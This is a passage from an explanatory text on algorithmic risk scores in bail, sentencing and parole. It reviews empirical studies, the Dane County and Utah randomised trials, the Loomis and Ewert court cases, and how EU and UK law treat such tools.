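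### The New York bail simulation

A judge could still do better than a formula by noticing things that aren't in the file. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested this on bail decisions, using records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained boosted decision trees to predict who would miss court, the only risk New York law then allowed judges to consider.

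Comparing the algorithm with judges is difficult because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, a problem called selective labels. The researchers worked around it by using differences between judges. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 miss court. Strict judges release 80, of whom 15 miss court. If chance largely determines who hears each case, the two sets of 100 defendants should be alike. The researchers can then take the 90 people the lenient judges released, whose behaviour is on record, and use the algorithm to choose the ten riskiest to detain. If six of those ten missed court, 12 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 15 of the 80 released by the strict judges.

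In the real data, the algorithm's choices beat those of the stricter judges. Judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56% of those they released missed court. The researchers projected that if the algorithm decided every case, missed court dates would fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population would fall by up to 41.9% with no more missed court dates. The main simulation measured failure to appear, although people often quote these figures as cuts in "crime", the paper's shorthand for the outcome. The researchers also projected fewer new arrests, and thought the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities in detention.

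The comparison between lenient and strict judges does not require guessing how detained people would have behaved, but it tests the algorithm only on defendants whom lenient judges had released. The citywide projections do require a guess, because the algorithm would release some people whom every judge might have jailed. The researchers assumed that these people would behave like released defendants with the same recorded facts. If judges had jailed them for good reasons missing from the records, the projections are too optimistic. However, the researchers still found gains when they assumed that detained defendants were riskier than they looked.

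Judges may also care about things besides missed court dates, such as a defendant's children or the risk of violence, so a decision that looks like a bad forecast may be a reasonable choice. Ashesh Rambachan studied New York judges with this problem in mind, and Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his estimate that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes about misconduct risk. This is a more modest claim than saying that judges in general forecast badly.

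The largest assumption is that the algorithm decides. In real courts it advises, and judges need not take the advice.

### Kentucky: fading use and protection from blame

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk scores compulsory in bail decisions. In the months that followed, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, described in The Intercept (2020). By early 2016, more than half the gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. The state's switch to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2013 evidently didn't restore the effect.

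The effect on jail releases was much smaller. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, put the rise in releases at 4 percentage points, compared with the 37 points that would have followed if judges had always accepted the recommendation. Some defendants who no longer had to post bail would presumably have paid it anyway. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased. Kentucky could have produced the same small increases in releases and misconduct without a score, by telling judges to release more people.

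The economist Alex Albright asked why the law had any effect. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*, Kentucky had been scoring defendants since 1976, so the forecast was not new. In June 2011, judges also began receiving a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants below a cut-off. This let Albright compare defendants on either side of the cut-off, before and after that date. If judges treated the recommendation purely as information about risk, it should have made no difference. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* reports that it made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases.

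Albright explains this by judges' wish to avoid blame. If a judge releases Daniel and he commits a burglary the next week, everyone can see the mistake, but the judge is blamed less if the official recommendation was to release him. The explanation fits the evidence, though a new law also backed the recommendation, and a score without such backing might protect judges less. The same incentive presumably discourages judges from releasing people with high scores. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation has nobody to share the blame with, much like the English probation officer who lost his job after rating Damien Bendall's risk too low.

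Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same level of risk. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants all score just below the cut-off, and judges override the recommendation for 40 of the Black defendants and 30 of the white ones. Ten more Black defendants then need money to get out, even though all 200 received the same recommendation. An earlier paper by Albright, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that judges in whiter counties changed their practice more, which was a second source of disparity.

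Stevenson, by contrast, found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she adjusted for regional trends. The two results are compatible because Albright measured the kind of bail judges set, while Stevenson measured who stayed in jail. Her adjustment also removes most of any gap that arises between regions. Testing a formula for bias is not enough if judges apply it unevenly.

### Virginia: leniency towards the young

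Sentencing judges in Virginia have had risk scores since the early 2000s. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac examined how felony sentences changed after the state adopted the scores. In response to the scores, judges gave shorter sentences to low-scoring people and longer ones to high-scoring people. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

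Age was part of the reason. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it adds many points to most risk scores. Under the federal PATTERN scale, a man under 26 gets 35 points for his age alone, and the medium-risk band starts at 40. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. Judges in Virginia kept giving young defendants shorter sentences despite their high scores.

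A sentencing judge who does this may know that the young man is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence would be unjust. Stevenson and Doleac point out that earlier studies may have overstated judges' forecasting mistakes by counting such decisions as errors. This objection is weaker for the New York simulation because blame isn't supposed to affect bail decisions, though judges may let it. A score can also achieve less if judges won't hold youth against people, because youth is one of its best predictors.

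*Judging Risk*, a study by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, found that judges in Virginia varied widely in their use of risk assessment, even though other states regarded Virginia's tool as a model. Judges surveyed for the study were also divided over whether risk assessment belongs in sentencing.

Results were more encouraging in Pennsylvania, where Richard Berk (2017) studied what happened when the parole board began receiving machine-learning forecasts. The board's overall release rate didn't change, but it released a different mix of people, and Berk concluded that, on balance, rearrests fell for both violent and non-violent crimes. The forecasts distinguished people likely to be arrested for violence from those likely to be arrested for something else, which a single score for any reoffending cannot do.

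### Which overrides help

An override helps when the official knows a relevant fact that the score leaves out, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how often bail judges' overrides help in this way. They studied a large mid-Atlantic US city that was among the first to introduce a pretrial tool. Judges there often overrode the tool's recommendation, for both low-scoring and high-scoring defendants.

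Judges who release more people usually see more misconduct, regardless of their skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who releases 80% of defendants with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. Some of the people the rule would release had been jailed, so the researchers estimated how they would have behaved by extrapolating from strict judges to lenient ones, much as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull did in New York.

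Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, a figure Angelova and colleagues kept in the version published in 2025. Nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. This gives some support to the Dutch training podcast that compared officers' judgement to a coin toss, but the finding covers only overrides in one American city.

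The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They were no more experienced than their colleagues and had similar politics, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the tool about as often and for seemingly similar defendants, so they seem to have differed in how they used information the tool lacked. When surveyed, they attached more importance to mental health, drug problems and money than the weaker judges did, and less to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They were also swayed by irrelevant earlier cases, detaining more low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

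This last habit may help explain why the use of scores fades. A judge who follows a tool for several years will eventually release someone who does something terrible, but will never hear about the detained people who would have been harmless. Nobody has tested this explanation in Kentucky or Virginia, so it is only a guess there.

Based on these figures, barring all judges from overriding the tool would improve the average decision, but it would also prevent overrides by the judges who do better than the tool. A court could let those judges override and restrict the others, but it would need years of outcomes to identify them. The comparison is also valid only if misconduct is the only thing that should count.

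### The Dane County trial

The studies so far relied on comparisons found in existing records, but researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the PSA to the commissioner, the official who decides bail, in half of first hearings and withheld it in the rest. Case numbers, which the court issued in order of arrival, determined whether the commissioner received the PSA, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The commissioner chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", a promise to return that requires no payment.

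The latest published analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. Later arrests are harder to analyze because the first decision may affect whether someone comes back to court at all. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) addresses this problem. The next table, calculated from the counts in the preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows how often the commissioner imposed cash bail.

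| PSA recommendation | Cash bail when commissioner did not see the PSA | Cash bail when commissioner saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The PSA changed who got cash bail, but the number of people who got it stayed almost the same. Commissioners rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail.

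To test whether these decisions were better, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: imposing cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone whom police then arrested. Nobody can observe the first error directly, but randomisation makes it possible to compare how often it happens in each half of a trial. Suppose each half has 1,000 people, including the same unknown number who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If 600 people in the first half get signature bonds and stay out of trouble, and 620 in the second half do, the second half has 20 fewer cases of needless cash bail, whatever the unknown number is.

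By this method, the PSA did not significantly change the rate of either error, overall or for any group by race or sex. The researchers found that showing the PSA was worthwhile only for people with high scores and a violence flag. Showing it only in those cases would prevent about one error in every 100 decisions.

The researchers also estimated that following the PSA's recommendation in every case would have led to needless cash bail much more often than the commissioners' decisions did. They judge the commissioners' decisions better if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed new arrest. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, also did worse than the commissioners, though its results are a poor guide to how 2026 models would do.

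This result rests on a different comparison from the finding that algorithms beat 90% of judges, which it seems to contradict. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, while in Dane County the PSA's recommendations called for cash bail in about 36% of cases and the commissioners imposed it in 25%. A harsher rule will nearly always make more errors of the first kind. A higher cut-off in the county's grid might have prevented some of them without any change to the score, but it wouldn't have solved the whole problem, because the harsher recommendations did not clearly cover more of the people who were later arrested.

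Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final analysis. The final report reached much the same conclusion. Its summary in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) shows that people who scored 5 for a new arrest got signature bonds in 45% of cases with the PSA and 58% without it. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But 28% of people in the PSA group had a new arrest or similar event, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed court dates, violence, days in jail and racial disparities showed no significant change either.

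Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low ones. In Multnomah County, the rate of missed court dates tripled between the lowest score and the highest. Bail may also have little effect on behavior. Griffin and colleagues estimate that requiring cash would change the behavior of only about 5% of arrested people.

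If that estimate is right, the trial could not have found much of an effect. The PSA increased agreement between commissioners and the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points. If one in twenty of the people affected responded to the change, the PSA would change the behaviour of about three people in every 1,000, and some of those changes would cancel out. Griffin and colleagues say that the PSA had no effect on these outcomes, but a trial like this could not detect an effect that small.

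The trial's design may also have hidden part of the effect. Commissioners heard cases with and without the PSA, so they could have learned from the PSA cases which facts to look for in the others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the county's data to simulate several judges with different habits, and examined how much the measured effect depends on the judges' behaviour and on how a trial assigns cases.

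### The Utah trial

A second trial, in four Utah counties, tested the PSA with much stricter judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from the trial. The judges made their first bail decision from documents alone, without a hearing or lawyers. They saw the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account, any criminal history they chose to look up and, for a random half of defendants, the PSA. The sample left out people with out-of-state records that the software couldn't read.

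The next table compares the two trials. The figures on decisions and the Utah arrest rates are calculated from the published tables.

| | Dane County, no PSA | Dane County, PSA | Utah, no PSA | Utah, PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release without cash bail | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge released without cash bail | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
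| New arrest or similar event | 27% | 28% | 16% | 17% |

In Utah, the PSA raised the share of people released without cash bail by about 5 percentage points. Judges still required cash bail from 72% of the people for whom the PSA recommended none, down from 80% without the PSA. The Utah arrest rates cover two years, while the Dane County rates cover only the time before the case ended, so the rates can be compared within each trial but not between the two. The one-point difference in Utah could easily be due to chance.

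Imai and colleagues argue that judges need to know how their decision would change a person's risk, which a single risk score doesn't show. Suppose Daniel and another man have the same score because each has a 30% chance of a new arrest if released without cash bail. Cash bail would cut the other man's risk to 10% but leave Daniel's at 30%. The researchers propose "triage scores" that would account for the risk both with and without bail. They sort people into four groups: those who would avoid arrest either way, those whose arrest bail would prevent, those whose arrest bail would cause, and those who would be arrested either way.

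Nobody can see which type a person is, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened under the decision the judge did not make. They assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the judge and the outcome. That is more believable in Utah than in most courts because the researchers had the same papers as the judges and used a language model to account for the officers' written statements. Their verdict on the PSA still depends on how much harm they attribute to cash bail: the more harm, the better the decisions made with the PSA look, because judges who saw it demanded cash less often.

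### Where the studies agree

Officials respond to scores, but only partly. In both trials the PSA raised judges' agreement with its recommendations by about 6 percentage points, although judges in the two places had started with very different practices. The recommendations were almost equally lenient in the two trials, with about 65% for release without cash bail. That was more lenient than existing practice in Utah and slightly harsher in Dane County. The Hill reported a similar contrast between places that adopted pretrial tools. Detention fell sharply in New Jersey, rose in Lucas County, Ohio, and fell briefly in Kentucky. New Jersey rewrote its bail law at the same time, so the drop there can't be credited entirely to the score.

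The field studies have also found much smaller benefits than the New York simulation projected, with Pennsylvania's parole board the main exception. The newer evidence mostly confirms earlier findings, and *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) concludes from the whole literature that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. One new finding comes from Utah, where a score led strict judges to require cash bail from fewer people, with no detectable rise in new arrests.

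## The law on secret, mistaken or binding scores

A person's chances of successfully challenging a risk score depend on where they live and what they object to. American courts have mostly dealt with secret formulas, while Canada's Supreme Court has dealt with an untested tool. European law limits some kinds of crime prediction and decisions that a computer makes alone.

### Secret formulas: the Loomis case

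The best-known American ruling is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. It also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be.

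The prosecutor urged the judge to use the scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history and the risk assessment suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis got six years in prison and five under supervision.

He argued that using COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure, because Northpointe kept the formula secret and he could not check whether the score was accurate. He also argued that the score described a group, so he was not sentenced as an individual, and that COMPAS took his sex into account.

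The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments, with no dissent. On secrecy, it reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 arrests. The court said he could have corrected any wrong answer or argued that other facts made the score misleading.

Being able to check the inputs is a weak answer to Loomis's complaint, because a defendant can check every input and still miss a mistake in the calculation. For seven years, the Dutch probation service ran OxRec with its formulas swapped, and nobody could have found that fault by rereading a client's answers. Even if Loomis had found a wrong answer, he couldn't have worked out how much it had raised his score.

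On the second argument, the court accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. A young, unemployed man who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision can score medium or high for violence without ever having been violent. But the court thought a judge could still individualize the sentence by weighing the score with other evidence.

The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis said the formula counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compared each person with others of the same sex. The court held that either use made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. He had not claimed a breach of equal protection, the constitutional rule against unequal treatment, so the court did not decide whether a more accurate score can still be unlawful discrimination.

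### What Wisconsin judges may do with a score

The ruling allows a judge to consider COMPAS when diverting a low-risk person from prison, setting conditions of supervision, or assessing whether someone can live safely in the community. The judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The chief justice added that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it.

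These limits are hard to apply. For someone like Loomis, deciding that he can't live safely in the community is very close to deciding that he must go to prison. Loomis's judge mentioned the score while ruling out probation. The higher court accepted this because the judge later said he would have passed the same sentence without it. Judges can nearly always make that claim, which defendants can hardly disprove.

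Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also carry five warnings:

- Northpointe has refused to reveal how the formula weighs its factors.
- The scores identify groups, not individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had finished testing it on people in Wisconsin. Such tools need regular monitoring and updating.
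- Its developers designed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The warnings give a judge reasons to doubt a particular score, but the judge can't tell from them how much to discount it, such as whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or ignore it altogether.

The justices themselves had trouble understanding COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides how it works and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," but it had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

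In 2017 the United States Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. That year the Kansas Court of Appeals held, in *State v. Walls*, that a judge had denied a man due process by refusing him access to the full LSI-R assessment used to set his probation conditions. The two rulings are compatible because Loomis had seen his answers and also wanted the formula. Iowa's Supreme Court left the due process question open in *State v. Gordon* (2018) because the defendant had not raised it before the sentencing judge.

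No court needs to settle the matter if an agency picks a tool with published weights, such as the Public Safety Assessment or PATTERN.

### Untested tools: the Ewert case

A published formula can still be wrong for a particular group. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples), is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. In April 2000 he began complaining that the prison service had assessed him with tools tested mostly on non-Indigenous people. The tools included the Static-99, a point scale for sexual and violent reoffending, and the PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist that staff also used to predict reoffending. The results counted in decisions about his security level, escorted absences and parole.

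The service admitted that it knew of no research supporting these tools for Indigenous prisoners. In 2005 it told Ewert that a review was under way, and courts then dismissed his first lawsuit partly because the review was unfinished. Ten years later a trial judge found no evidence that the service had completed it.

Ewert's expert witness was Stephen Hart, who had also questioned what can be inferred about one person from a group's reoffending rate. Hart thought the tools probably worked differently for Indigenous people, but could not say whether the difference was tolerable or profound. An appeal court ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results.

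The Supreme Court of Canada reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). A statute requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about prisoners as accurate as possible. The majority held that Ewert had to show only that the service had failed to take reasonable steps to check the scores, not that the scores were wrong. The service had done nothing for years despite knowing of the concern. The two dissenting judges thought the statute only required accurate records of facts such as age, convictions and test scores.

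The majority's approach puts the burden on the prison service, which can meet it and already holds much of the data. A prisoner has no means of following thousands of people after release.

The court said that if the service wanted to keep using the tools, it must at least research whether, and how far, they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, but it did not order a particular study. Depending on the results, the service might have to change how it used the tools or stop using them. The research could show that the tools overstated or understated Indigenous prisoners' risk. Among men released from American federal prisons, for instance, Native Americans reoffended more often than white men with the same PATTERN score.

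Ewert's victory was narrow in other ways. All nine judges rejected his constitutional claims, because uncertainty about a tool does not prove that it is arbitrary or that it overstates risk. The court declared that the service had broken the statute, but it did not forbid the tools or cancel any decision about Ewert, which he would have to challenge separately. Hill and Wolfe, in *Ewert v. Canada*, treat the case as about access to justice as well as equality, and it did take him 18 years to obtain the declaration.

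In 2022 Canada's Auditor General reported that the prison service was still placing Indigenous and Black men in maximum security at about twice the rate of other men. Staff make those placements with the help of a point scale that the *Ewert* ruling did not cover.

Wisconsin had not tested COMPAS on its own population either, but its court required only a warning. Much of the difference comes from the Canadian statute, which has no counterpart in *Loomis*.

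### When an official only repeats the score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a computer alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for police and other criminal justice authorities. Both allow exceptions if a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards.

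Officials who use risk tools normally avoid these rules because a person makes the final decision. But merely signing off a score is not enough. The Dutch data protection authority says that whoever intervenes must be able to judge whether the result is right in each case, which requires understanding how the process works and how it influences the decision.

The Dutch Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid saw a risk that probation officers fell short of this. It cites a university study which found that OxRec's result was the strongest influence on officers' ratings for violent reoffending. Officers agreed with the three points-based scales for sexual offences in 82% of cases, compared with 78% for OxRec, although those scales, unlike OxRec, showed them the points for each answer.

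A high rate of agreement with the tool doesn't settle the legal question of whether an officer made the decision. Suppose two officers each agree with the tool in 95 of 100 cases. One reads the file and writes down a rating before opening the score, while the other opens the score and copies it. Only the first has made a decision. A court would need to know what each officer read, how long they took and whether they felt free to disagree.

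In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final decision. A defendant could argue the same about a risk score that a probation officer passes to a judge, but the argument would be harder to win because a judge hears from both sides before deciding.

Britain rewrote its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and an authority must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Act also permits more solely automated decisions, provided that the person can generally learn of the decision, contest it and ask for a human to step in. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data,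 such as health data. These limits could affect OASys, because Statewatch lists psychiatric treatment among the items behind two of the tool's older predictors.

A court sentencing Daniel would easily meet the British test. Probation's planned risk tiers look more open to challenge if staff simply accept the tier the predictors produce.

Louisiana's parole law would plainly fail a test that required human involvement, because a moderate score ends a prisoner's case before any board member considers it. The United States has no general rule against automated decisions, so prisoners there must rely on other arguments, such as the constitutional ban on increasing the punishment for a crime after it was committed.

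### The EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

Other AI tools for predicting reoffending are "high-risk", so agencies may use them only under strict conditions. Among other things, agencies must manage risks, control data quality, document the system, keep logs and ensure human oversight.

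The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid classes OxRec as high-risk rather than banned because, although OxRec predicts crime by profiling, the officer's final estimate also draws on other information. That reasoning gets weaker the more closely officers follow the score. If OxRec decided cases by itself, as TIGER's rating does in Louisiana, it would probably be illegal.

The inspectorate says that most of the high-risk duties will apply to OxRec from 2 August 2030. That date is right for a system that a public authority already uses and does not substantially change. For new high-risk systems of this type, the Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone that date to 2 December 2027, leaving the 2030 deadline for older public systems unchanged.

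An older system loses its extra time to comply if its design changes significantly after the general start date, so a redesign could bring the duties forward. Correcting the swapped formulas probably wouldn't count as a significant change, since it only restores the intended design, but refitting OxRec without neighbourhood and income might. The probation service therefore has a reason to finish any refit before December 2027.

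Data protection duties apply before these dates. The inspectorate found that the probation service had never carried out the privacy assessment that the GDPR requires for profiling tools, either for OxRec or for the three sexual-offence scales.

### Whether a regression formula is AI

The AI Act's duties apply only if a tool is AI. The Dutch probation service said OxRec was not AI because it does not keep learning while in use. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid replied that the Act doesn't require this. Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, but it must infer from its inputs how to produce an output such as a prediction.

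In the inspectorate's view, OxRec does infer. Its developers gave a computer the records of Swedish prisoners, each labelled with whether and when the person reoffended, and the computer worked out the weights. That is supervised machine learning, even though the method, Cox regression, dates from the 1970s. The inspectorate decided that the STATIC-99R and the other two sexual-offence scales were not AI, because people devised their rules.

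Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, find the first conclusion defensible but uncertain. In a classical regression the computer only estimates the weights, whereas a neural network also finds combinations of variables. This difference does not cleanly separate statistics from machine learning, because the simple method behind many spam filters also just estimates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists call it machine learning. The two fields are usually distinguished by purpose: statisticians mainly want to explain, and machine-learning researchers want to predict. By that standard OxRec falls on the AI side, because it is built to predict.

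They are less convinced by the distinction between OxRec and the STATIC-99R. The exception for rules written by people seems meant for simple software, such as a program that lists every customer who bought a product last month. The STATIC-99R's rules also came from data, because its developers chose items that were associated with reoffending in past cases. The inspectorate's distinction would produce odd results elsewhere too. The whole-number scales that Singh and Castillo tested in Catalonia would count as AI because a computer searched for the weights, while a very similar scale with hand-picked points would not. An official could even fill in some of these scales on paper, without a machine.

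England has a similar disagreement over whether OASys uses AI. By the Dutch inspectorate's reasoning, the OASys predictors are AI. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues, in their paper for the probation inspectorate, write that OASys "does not incorporate AI" and contrast it with machine learning. Yet their list of AI technologies includes "statistical prediction models", which describes the OASys predictors well. Statewatch says that OASys does use machine learning, which it defines as a system that learns from data to adapt the way it works. That definition wrongly suggests that the formulas adjust themselves as officers use them. Analysts derived the weights from past cases, but the weights stay fixed until the Ministry of Justice replaces them.

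The label has little legal effect in England, where the AI Act does not apply and the data protection rules cover any automated profiling. It would not have helped Loomis or Ewert either, because their rights did not depend on the type of formula. But in the EU, it determines whether an agency must meet the high-risk duties and whether the ban on prediction by profiling applies.

Bijlsma and colleagues point out that a broad reading of "AI" could include the ordinary statistics that banks use for credit scores and doctors use for heart disease. A narrow reading would leave people unprotected in a field that the Act expressly names as high-risk. Bijlsma and colleagues do not choose between the two. For criminal justice, the broad reading seems better, because most tools that predict reoffending are regressions or point scales, and a high-risk class that excluded them would be nearly empty.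 The European Commission's guidelines also tend to support the broad reading, but they are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say.
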